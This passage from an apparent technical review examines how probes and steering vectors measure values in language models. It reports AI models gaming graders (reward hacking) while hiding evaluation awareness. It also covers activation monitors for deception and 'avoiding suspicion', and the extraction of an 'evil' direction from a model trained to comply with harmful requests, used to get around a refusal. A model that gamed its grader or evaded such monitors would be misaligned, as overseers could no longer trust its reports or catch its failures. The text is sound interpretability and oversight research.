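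That is far below the 72.5 percent that two components captured among Schwartz's ten values, or the 82.5 percent that Pan and colleagues kept with four dimensions. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one study measured directions inside a model, another annotations of questions, and the third labels on responses. But each is a share of the variation among concepts already on a list, so a high figure doesn't mean that a few probes cover most of a model's values. A high figure is also easy to get from a short list of related concepts.

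### Developers' specifications and risk lists

Developers describe the values they want a model to have in a specification, and keep a risk list of failures they fear or have already seen. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, draw on both. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 on how well it adhered to the company's "constitution" for Claude. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers behaviours such as cooperating with misuse, ignoring explicit constraints and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Each of these behaviours suggests an internal concept to probe.

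Anthropic also monitored Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations on a large scale during training. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online digest of the model's system card, an automated pipeline identified sparse-autoencoder features for concepts including reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the digest, lists other learned features, such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic looked for features with a causal effect on the model's output using gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker.

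This approach focuses on what could do harm, and it can reveal things that a catalogue of conversations would miss. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that about 24 percent of training episodes involved a hidden awareness of being graded in coding environments where the model could easily game the grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness, which was visible only through tools that read its internal state.

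This kind of monitor can detect a risk only if someone has thought of it and the dictionary contains a suitable feature. Risk lists are based on past incidents and published worries, so they are likely to miss failures that nobody has seen yet. Developers may also be slow to suspect values that benefit them.

### When a listed concept has no working probe

Listing a concept doesn't guarantee a probe for it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract directions for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took the traits from the literature on psychotherapy, personality, education and AI agents, and included both desirable and undesirable ones in each domain. The list still omits self-preservation and loyalty to the developer.

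For each trait, they instructed the model to express it in one set of responses and to avoid it in another, and took the difference of means. They then steered along this direction at increasing strengths, while gpt-oss-20b scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses expressed the trait. They sorted the traits into three classes:

- *Natural* traits scored at least 70 without steering, and steering added no more than 10 points.
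- *Steerable* traits scored below 70 without steering, and steering added at least 10 points.
- *Intractable* traits scored below 70 and gained no more than 10 points, or the model's responses gave no usable contrast to extract a direction from.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
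| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5, plus "evil" |

The classes are coarse, and up to ten traits per model changed class when Zeng and colleagues moved the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15. But the broad pattern remained, and it fits what developers train for. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The ten traits the psychologist marked as undesirable, such as premature reassurance, were absent by default but mostly easy to bring out.

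A trait in the natural class that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points from it, so the experiment can't show whether the trait's direction works. Only the steerable traits, 28 of 53 in one model and 18 of 53 in the other, have directions that passed a causal test. That test was incomplete because Zeng and colleagues didn't compare the directions with random ones of the same size.

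Extraction can fail if the model won't produce examples of the trait. When the instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so there were no evil responses to subtract the ordinary ones from. Evil text from another source would be a poor substitute, because a probe fitted to it might only track the topic of the text.

Zeng and colleagues got around the refusals by using a version of the same model that other developers had trained to comply with harmful requests. They extracted the direction from that version and added it to the original model. At the best layer and strength, the original model's responses scored 61.6 for evil on average. The standard deviation was 44, close to the largest possible for that average, so most responses must have scored either very high or very low. In some responses, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading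 towards harmful content, and then turned back. The original model's refusal to produce examples therefore didn't mean that it lacked a direction that could make it behave badly.

### Building the list

The first step is to state in one sentence which population of concepts the probes should cover. For a coding agent, it might be "anything that could change what this model does when it works unsupervised on a company's code". A catalogue of chat conversations would then be a poor source of concepts on its own, because few of those conversations involve such work.

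The researcher should then draw concepts from at least two independent sources and record where each concept came from. Two lists aren't independent if one was derived from the other, as when a language model generates a list starting from Schwartz's values. A psychological theory and a catalogue compiled from the agent's own transcripts would be a better pair. The researcher can later use the overlap between independent lists to estimate how many concepts both missed.

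Before fitting any probes, researchers should set aside some of the concepts to test the finished set. Choosing these at random keeps researchers from picking easy ones. But if "kindness" is held out while "care" and "compassion" stay in, the probes will probably respond to kindness anyway, so it is worth also holding out at least one whole family of related concepts.

Finally, the researcher should record every failed extraction and the reason for it. Suppose a researcher holds out ten of 60 concepts and tries to extract probes for the other 50. Of these, 38 yield working probes, seven yield probes that fail on new texts, and five yield nothing because the model won't produce examples. If the researcher reports only "38 validated probes", readers can't tell that 12 of the 50 attempts failed. The five refusals need the most attention, since a model is most likely to refuse examples of the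 traits that its developers tried hardest to suppress.

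## Checking whether one direction is enough for each concept

A probe can pass its tests and still cover only part of the concept it is named after. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim that it would otherwise contradict, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user directly. It concludes that these are separate behaviours, so a probe fitted to examples of praise may miss sycophantic agreement.

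A probe can also capture more than the concept it is meant to measure. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction extracted for sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against it also reduced a model's agreement with correct facts, by 30 percent under a neutrally worded prompt.

### The refit test

Deleting a concept's direction can show whether the model relies on the concept, but only if the deletion removes the concept from the layer. Checking this takes little compute. The researcher subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction, h′ = h − (w·h)w, and fits a new probe to what remains. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the concept is still in the layer.

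Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem using a model that stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the first probe uses only the first number. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe always outputs zero, but a new probe can recover y perfectly from the second number. The deletion breaks the model's behaviour if later layers use the first copy, even though y is still in the layer. It changes nothing if they use the second copy, even if the model depends on y completely, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

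Jiang ran the test on small networks of five types, each with four layers of 128 numbers. The networks had learned to track a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. In 58 of 60 runs, deleting one direction changed the accuracy of a refitted probe by no more than 0.02. For a small transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the same tasks, and reports that refitted probes recovered accuracy in every case tested.

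A second copy doesn't harm a monitor as long as both copies agree. But suppose the first number represents praise, the second represents agreement with false claims, and the two always occur together in the training texts. The refit test gives the same result as before. When the model later endorses a false claim without a compliment, the activation is (0, 1), and a probe along the first number reads zero. So a researcher can use a successful refit to decide where to look, but can only find out whether the probe misses anything by testing it on texts that contain either praise or agreement with false claims, but not both.

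### Removing every linear trace

If one deletion leaves the concept readable, the researcher can keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept and take its direction, w₁.
2. Subtract from every activation its projection onto w₁.
3. Fit a new classifier to the result. Its direction, w₂, is at right angles to w₁. Subtract the projection onto w₂ as well.
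4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the procedure to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represented words in earlier language systems. A linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy at first, but with only 49.3 percent accuracy after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network could still separate them with 85 percent accuracy, because the procedure removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

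Jiang deleted the whole set of collected directions from the running models and measured the relative loss, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the original margin over chance. For example, a model that falls from 98 to 64 percent on a task where guessing gives 50 has a relative loss of 34/48, or 0.71. On parity, the relative loss was 0.71 on average for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba. Deleting random subspaces of the same size, 256 dimensions out of 768, gave relative losses of 0.024 and 0.013.

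Deleting single directions had suggested that these models hardly used the parity information. The larger deletion shows that they depend on something in the subspace. The true dependence may be stronger, since only 4 of the 16 cases at this scale reached chance before Jiang's limit on the number of directions. The random control is just as important, because deleting 256 random directions lowered Pythia's performance on the bracket task by 0.418. A large drop on that task would therefore be much weaker evidence that the model depends on the subspace.

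One small Mamba network was an exception. Removing 23 directions lowered a new parity probe's score to 0.514, about chance, yet the network still solved the task. It may have kept the answer in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

There is also a way to erase a concept in one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess exactly when the activations for each label have the same mean. (This holds for the usual convex training losses.) So the eraser only has to bring the means together, and the method does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

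r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions linked to the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that P projects onto at most one direction when the concept has two values.

The two-number model of honesty had group means of (3, 2) and (1, 1), a difference of means of (2, 1) and a discriminant along (1, 2). If the two groups are equally common, μ is (2, 1.5) and the formula becomes

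r(x) = x − (2, 1) × [(1, 2)·(x − μ)]/4

The eraser measures honesty along the discriminant and subtracts it along the difference of means. Both group means move to (2, 1.5), so a linear classifier can no longer separate the groups.

Iterative projection needs a second round on the same model, even though the groups differ along only one direction. The first round deletes the classifier's direction, (1, 2), which leaves activations that vary only along (2, −1). The group means still differ on that axis, and a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.84 originally. Projecting out the difference of means would have taken one round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) also found that, for word vectors, a single projection of this kind protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection.

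A refitted probe can succeed only because the first probe was tilted away from the difference of means to avoid noise. The refit test can't distinguish this from a second component of the concept. One-step erasure can't show whether there is a second component either, because it needs only one direction for any two-valued label, even one that combines praise and agreement.

A concept can remain readable even after perfect linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable among nurses. Similarly, a researcher might erase honesty on average but leave it readable in medical conversations. A network may also learn to encode the concept non-linearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a toy network in which researchers repeatedly erased a variable's linear encoding during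 training. When they updated the eraser only occasionally, the network rebuilt a linear code between updates. When they updated it frequently, the network learned a code that linear probes couldn't read, but a non-linear probe still recovered 99 percent of the variable's variance.

### Why the number of rounds isn't a dimension

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds needed to erase a concept does not measure how many dimensions it takes up. Ravfogel and colleagues used iterative erasure when they wrote that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender information in word vectors. Running the same procedure on honesty would therefore not establish how many dimensions honesty takes up.

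Their example has a concept S and an unrelated quantity N, which vary independently. The label is positive whenever S is. The activation is

X = (S + aN, N)

If a is 0, the activation is (S, N). The first probe points along (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves only N, so the procedure stops after one round.

If a is 1, the activation is (S + N, N). This change of coordinates, called a shear, loses no information. One probe along (1, −1) still recovers S exactly, because (S + N) − N = S. Setting the first number to zero still removes the concept in one edit. Iterative projection, however, subtracts the part of the activation along (1, −1). What remains lies along (1, 1) and is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe can use this to guess the label correctly about 65 percent of the time, so the procedure deletes a second direction. The concept has one dimension for every value of a, but the procedure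 deletes two directions unless a is 0, when it deletes one.

The gap can be much larger. For a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional space, the count was two in the original coordinates and eight after every distortion tested. Jin and colleagues also tested a procedure that removes two directions per round on 4,000 samples of a two-dimensional concept in a four-dimensional space. With a = 1, it ran for an average of 5.75 rounds, so counting two directions per round would give more than eleven directions in a space with only four dimensions. A weak shear of 0.25 did not change the count, because the leftover signal was too small to pass the stopping rule.

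The number of directions counted for a concept depends on the coordinates and the counting procedure as well as on the concept. A trained model has definite coordinates, so the count in those coordinates is a fact about the model. But a network that applied the shear and then undid it in the next layer would behave in exactly the same way and have a different count.

Researchers can still report the accuracy of new probes after each round, measured on texts not used to fit the eraser, as long as they also state the probe type, its regularisation, how they measured angles and when they stopped. The number of rounds and the number of dimensions removed are separate figures. A drop in behavioural performance after deletion is also still valid evidence about the deleted subspace, provided that it is compared with the effect of deleting a random subspace of the same size.

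Jin and colleagues show that the count stops depending on the coordinates if the researcher measures angles in a way that changes with the coordinates, for example by using the covariance of the activations. In the eight-number test, this gave a count of two every time. But covariance is only one such choice, and there is no particular reason to treat it as the right one for measuring meaning.

### Refusal: one direction or many

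Researchers have argued more about the number of directions for refusal than for any other concept. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model declines a request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. A cone contains all combinations of its basis directions with weights of zero or more, so with two basis directions it is a quarter of a plane.

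The basis directions of a cone are orthogonal, but they aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues show that intervening on one direction can change the effect of another orthogonal direction, because later layers combine them. Their stricter test therefore requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected throughout the network. Several refusal directions passed this test. A low cosine between two probes therefore isn't enough to show that they measure independent things.

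In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of reasons for refusing, including hate speech, questions with no definite answer, requests with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, which correspond to angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

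Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. At the strengths selected for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful requests and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Rates this close to 100 percent could mask differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in the other two models, and Qwen-7B refused only 50 percent of harmful requests when steered along it.

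The style of refusal did change. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgments or warnings about illegality. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse-autoencoder features. The categories share a core set of refusal features, and each also has some of its own.

One direction can be enough to detect refusal even if a model has many refusal directions. If eleven such directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, a probe along their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each, so it could detect that the model is about to refuse. But the probe responds equally to all eleven, so one direction isn't enough to tell whether the model declines out of concern for harm or because it is confused.

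Probes for moral concepts wouldn't fill the gap either. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built a three-dimensional moral subspace for OLMo-3-7B from three collections of moral texts. The refusal direction's projection onto that subspace had only a tenth of the direction's full length, or 1 percent of its squared length.

Such comparisons are meaningful only at some tokens. At the last token before the model's answer, where the refusal decision forms, activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Random directions matched to the data had up to 0.56 of their length in the moral subspace at that token, while moral directions had 0.40 to 0.47. A low overlap there is therefore not evidence that a direction lacks moral content.

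### Concepts that lie on curves

When a concept comes in degrees, its activations may follow a curve instead of a straight line as the degree increases. Suppose a model represents deference to the user along a half-circle, from no deference at (1, 0) through moderate deference at (0, 1) to total deference at (−1, 0). A researcher has only ordinary conversations, so she fits a probe that separates no deference from moderate deference. Its direction is (−0.71, 0.71).

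| Deference | Activation | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | −0.71 |
| Slight | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Moderate | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Strong | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Total | (−1, 0) | 0.71 |

The probe ranks the first four levels correctly, but it gives the same reading for total deference as for moderate deference. An accuracy test on ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal this. Steering also goes wrong on a curve, because the point halfway between no deference and total deference is (0, 0), which isn't on the curve.

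In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's average and spread. As they varied the average from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a curve. A probe that separated an average of 300 from one of 350 worked fairly well on nearby averages but was less accurate on more distant ones.

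They also tried to steer the model from an average of 300 to 500 by moving its activations in a straight line towards those for 700. When the average reached 500, the model's predictions were far too spread out. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to its correct value.

The solution for reading is to use several probes, each covering part of the curve. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one for each of nine averages and could identify the correct average with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. They could also estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without refitting. In the deference example, adding a second probe that separates moderate from total deference would be enough to tell all five levels apart. But fitting it requires texts from the whole range, and extreme cases are the hardest to collect.

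### Adding dimensions, and checking what they cover

Giving each concept a subspace instead of one direction doesn't always help. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), one direction separated literal from figurative uses of nouns with an AUC of about 0.9 in later layers. Subspaces of two to four dimensions did worse, because the extra directions mostly carried unrelated variation.

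Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested whether one direction is enough for factual correctness in eleven models. When they selected the dimensions most closely related to the labels, probe performance peaked at two to eight dimensions in every model. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. They also swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers, and found that at most five dimensions could change the model's judgment.

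The training texts mattered at least as much. Probes trained on one set of questions scored AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other sets, which is close to chance. Training on several sets raised the AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. So when a probe for honesty fails on new texts, researchers should try more varied examples before adding dimensions.

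Accuracy on labelled texts doesn't show whether a representation covers all the forms a concept can take. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAXBENCH* by comparing ten methods for recovering a concept's representation, using four models and six concepts, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from each recovered representation, steered the model with each point and had another language model judge the output. A representation is *exclusive* if the outputs mention only the intended concept, and *complete* if they mention its full range. If the points drawn for "animals" produced only mammals, the representation would be incomplete. To make the test harder, they left out some instances, or a whole category such as reptiles, when fitting the representation.

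The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines both qualities with fluency and how well the model follows its instructions. In Gemma-3-1B, the best single direction scored 1.04, while subspaces fitted to the concept scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Most of that gap comes from centring the subspaces on the concept's average activation, rather than from their extra dimensions. The single directions started from zero. Sampling around the average in all directions, with no subspace, scored 1.39. This sampling did much worse in the other models, so the choice of directions mattered more there.

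For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve. It scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.33 for the best single direction and at most 1.84 for a subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subspaces did slightly better than the curve. Leaving out some days made the curve worse in every model for which both scores are available. No method consistently beat prompting the model to mention the concept, and prompting generally did better than all of them in the larger models. These representations therefore miss some of what the model can express.

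Values may not behave like animals or weekdays, but researchers can test them with the same design. For example, a researcher could fit a representation of cruelty to examples of mockery and violence, leave out neglect, and check whether steering with points from the representation ever produces neglect. Unlike the main kinds of animal, the forms of cruelty have no agreed list, so the result would apply only to the forms the researcher had thought of.

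## Measuring how much of the model's activity the probes account for

Every probe in a set can work well even if the set accounts for little of what a layer computes. To measure how much the set accounts for, a researcher can run the model on many ordinary texts, store the layer's activations and calculate how much of their variance lies in the span of the probed directions.

Let μ be the average activation and P the matrix that projects onto the span. The share of variance inside the span is

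mean of ‖P(h − μ)‖² ÷ mean of ‖h − μ‖²

If the matrix W has the probe directions as its columns, the orthogonal projection onto their span is P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ. The factor (WᵀW)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between probes. Without it, two probes that point in nearly the same direction would count the same variance twice.

Span coverage has the same form, but it uses only the value-relevant part of each activation, which nobody knows how to isolate. Total variance also includes variation due to the subject, language and grammar of the text, so a large share isn't always a good sign. In the two-number model of honesty, with equally common groups, the difference of means captures 74 percent of the variance, while the discriminant, the better probe, captures only 38 percent.

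Variance also leaves out anything constant. If a model favours its developer equally strongly in every text, the favouritism is part of μ and disappears when the researcher subtracts μ. A feature that varies only slightly may still determine an important choice.

### What chance would give

With k random directions in d dimensions, the average share is again k/d, or 5.9 percent for 240 directions in 4,096 dimensions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses random directions of this kind as its simplest baseline.

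If k directions are equally likely to point anywhere in a d-dimensional space, they capture k/d of the variance on average, however unevenly the activations vary. But researchers compute probe directions from activations, so the probes tend to point where activations vary most, and a few directions can hold nearly all the variance. In one set of features from a model that processes images and text, *SPACE* (2026) found 95 percent of the variance in 49 of 4,096 directions. By a rough calculation, 240 directions drawn at random from a distribution with variance this concentrated would capture more than 90 percent of it without representing any concept.

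A fairer baseline therefore uses the same texts as the probes. The researcher splits the texts at random into groups of the usual size, takes the difference between the mean activations of two groups, and repeats this until there are as many random directions as probes. If the real probes capture no more variance than these directions, the share they capture is not evidence that the chosen concepts are important in the model's activity.

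### The Assistant Axis study

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how much of a model's activity a long list of characters accounts for. They drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and had three open models play each one. They combined each role's five system prompts with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

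Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately for each role's full and partial performances, and kept only averages of at least ten responses. One role could therefore produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

They then subtracted the mean vector and computed the principal components. The *effective dimension* at 70 percent is the smallest number of components that together account for at least 70 percent of the total variance. If the variances along the components are 5, 3, 1 and 1, for example, the first component accounts for 50 percent and the first two for 80 percent, so the effective dimension is 2. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances, measures the same thing without a threshold. In this example it is 100/36,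 or about 2.8.

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, also drawn up with Claude Sonnet 4. For each trait, they took the average activation when the model showed the trait and subtracted the average when the model avoided it.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
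| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are very low, because reaching 70 percent would take more than 260 components in every model if the role vectors were unrelated and equally long. The first component of the roles separates characters that resemble an AI assistant, such as "consultant" and "reviewer", from fantastical ones, such as "bard" and "ghost". The first component of the traits is similar, with "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

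But the components of the role vectors accounted for much less of the models' ordinary activity. On 18,777 responses from a chat dataset, they captured between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the activation variance, depending on the model. This is well above the k/d baseline, which would be 5 to 10 percent even if we counted every role vector as a separate direction. Directions matched to the data would give a higher baseline.

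Lu and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. That is plausible, because chat responses range from computer code to condolences, and a model has to represent such differences to write the responses. But a value that nobody listed would also be in the remaining 66 to 81 percent, and the total doesn't distinguish it from syntax. The captured part also reflects more than character, since a bard uses different words from a consultant. The captured share could therefore be higher or lower than the models' true span coverage.

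Lu and colleagues suspect that their data miss some dimensions of persona, because the list is probably incomplete and the models play some roles imperfectly. They also take the low dimensionality as a sign that they have at least captured important components.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same results. They describe the seemingly endless range of characters as "surface variation on a handful of dimensions", but they caution that the evidence comes from one study with only 275 roles.

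### Why a list can look low-dimensional

The principal components of a list of directions describe only the variation within that list. As with the circle of values, an unlisted direction at right angles to all the listed ones doesn't affect the result, so a narrow list looks low-dimensional whatever it leaves out. If all 275 roles were kinds of cook, a few components would probably be enough to describe them, but we wouldn't conclude that those components covered most of human character.

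Short lists look low-dimensional even more easily, as Schwartz's ten values did. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) computed vectors for six emotions in 30 variations of model and data, and two components captured more than half the variance in every variation. Two components would capture 40 percent even if the six emotions were unrelated.

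A very long list can still miss a dimension if all its entries come from one source. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes how psychologists took half a century to reduce a list of 18,000 trait words to five factors, the Big Five. Replications in other languages found a sixth, honesty and humility, which a list of values should include.

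The second statement by Lu and colleagues would be justified if their list were a fair sample of the concepts that matter, because an unlisted concept would resemble the listed ones on average, and most of it would lie in the same few dimensions. But one language model helped write both the roles and the traits, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The responses also all came from chat, like the catalogue of values from Claude's conversations, so they would show little about how a model behaves as an agent.

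Geng and colleagues provide more independent support. Their list came from a website where volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each of 385 scales, they had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct act out both ends and took the difference between the average activations. Two components, which they interpret as intellectual competence and social warmth, captured 59 percent of the variance. The correlations between the model's vectors also closely matched the correlations between human ratings on the same scales (r = 0.77).

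Two lists from different sources both had few main dimensions, which makes it more likely that Lu and colleagues found the main ways a model represents differences between characters. But both lists cover how people and fictional characters differ, not everything that affects an assistant's choices. When Lu and colleagues passed the same responses through the base version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant, the first three components were nearly the same, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The space of roles therefore seems to come mostly from the text the model first learned from. A value that appeared later, such as a wish to please an automated grader, may lie outside it.

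Effective dimension can also stay the same when a model changes for the worse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that persona vectors in Qwen3 had a lower effective dimension, measured by participation ratio, after the model was fine-tuned on insecure code. But the ratio would not have changed if fine-tuning had moved every persona equally far in the same harmful direction, because its calculation subtracts the mean, which removes any shift the vectors share.

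### Leaving concepts out

A better test is to check whether the listed concepts predict one that the researcher has left out. If v is the held-out concept's vector and P projects onto the span of the others, the share of v outside the span is

r = ‖v − Pv‖² ÷ ‖v‖²

The researcher computes r for each concept and averages the results. If r is close to 0, the other directions already contain nearly all of the held-out one, and if it is close to 1, they would have captured almost none of the concept. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) splits vectors in the same way for a different purpose. It keeps only the part of each steering vector that lies inside the space of the model's usual activations, so that strong steering doesn't make the model's output incoherent.

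This result also needs a baseline. With 239 other concepts in 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has 94 percent of its squared length outside their span, but a random vector matched to the data might have much less. Suppose the average held-out concept has 20 percent of its squared length outside the span. If the figure for matched random vectors is 80 percent, the listed concepts predict the held-out one well, but if it is 25 percent, they predict it hardly better than they predict unrelated differences between texts.

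The measured vector also contains noise, because the researcher estimates it from a limited number of texts. Most of the noise falls outside the span and makes the concept look less covered than it is. To estimate the noise, the researcher can split the texts in half and compute the vector from each half. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of c, about 2c/(1 + c) of the squared length of the full vector is signal. With c = 0.82, that is 90 percent. A concept measured as 30 percent outside the span would then be about (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or 22 percent, outside.

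*From Stories to Features* (2026) used split halves in this way to compare 1,036 concept vectors. Even close neighbours on the list were further apart than noise would explain, so having many concepts on a list doesn't guarantee that the next one added will duplicate an existing one.

### Leaving out whole families

Near-synonyms make this test too easy, so the researcher also needs to run it on the whole families set aside when building the list. An invented example shows how much these families can change the result.

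Suppose a researcher lists 30 concepts, ten from each of three families: kindness, honesty and ambition. Each concept's vector has length 1, with 90 percent of its squared length along a direction its family shares and 10 percent along a direction of its own. All these directions are at right angles to one another. After the researcher subtracts the mean, two principal components capture 87 percent of the variance, so the list looks almost two-dimensional.

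The researcher now holds out one concept, such as compassion. If m other concepts from its family remain, the share of compassion outside the span is

r = 1 − 0.81m/(0.1 + 0.9m)

With all nine other concepts on the list, r, the share of the held-out concept that lies outside their span, is 11 percent. The list therefore seems to cover 89 percent of a new concept, whereas a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would be 99 percent outside the span. But if the researcher holds out the whole kindness family, every concept in it lies entirely outside the span of the other two families. The same would be true of a fourth family, such as self-preservation, that the researcher never thought of.

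The researcher can also plot how r changes as the list grows. This means starting with a few concepts, measuring r for those not yet included, adding more, and averaging over many random orders. In the invented model, with equal numbers of concepts from each family, the curve would look like this:

| Concepts probed per family | New concept from a listed family: share outside | New concept from an unlisted family: share outside |
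|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 2 | 15% | 100% |
| 4 | 12% | 100% |
| 9 | 11% | 100% |

The first curve drops quickly and then levels off just above 10 percent. A researcher who plotted only this curve might stop adding concepts because each new one changes so little, and more concepts *of the same kinds* would indeed add little to the span. The remaining 10 percent is specific to each concept, so no number of related probes would capture it.

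The researcher draws the second curve by adding one whole family at a time and, after each addition, measuring r only for concepts in the families not yet added. This curve never falls in the invented model, but it probably would in a real one, because families overlap, as Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions did. If the curve is still falling steeply at its end, another family would probably add something new. If it has levelled off near zero, a family missing from the list is less worrying, provided that it resembles the listed ones, which no curve drawn from the list can test.

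The result also depends on how the researcher defines a family. *ConceptBasis* (2026) merges synonyms and removes near-duplicates before building its set of directions, so that one concept can't easily be mistaken for another. Geng and colleagues grouped their scales by the human ratings, so the model's geometry didn't decide what counted as new. They linked any two scales whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, treated every connected chain as one cluster, and ignored all comparisons within clusters. The agreement between the model's correlations and the human ones fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71.

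However, chains can produce very large groups. Geng and colleagues' rule removed 15,297 of 73,920 pairs, which is possible only if at least one group contained more than 80 scales, and these are probably not all synonyms. It would be sensible to run a held-out test with both small and large families and report how much the result changes.

### What the template adds

Researchers usually extract all the concepts on a list with the same kind of prompt and subtract the same baseline text, so the resulting vectors share a component that comes from the procedure. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measured this for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. With a single baseline subtracted, the average cosine between two concept vectors was between 0.68 and 0.84, even though many of the concepts were unrelated.

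A shared template component makes coverage look much better than it is. Suppose 31 concept directions share only this component, which gives every pair a cosine of 0.75. If the researcher holds one out, 74 percent of its squared length lies in the span of the other 30. A completely new kind of value would therefore seem to be about three quarters covered.

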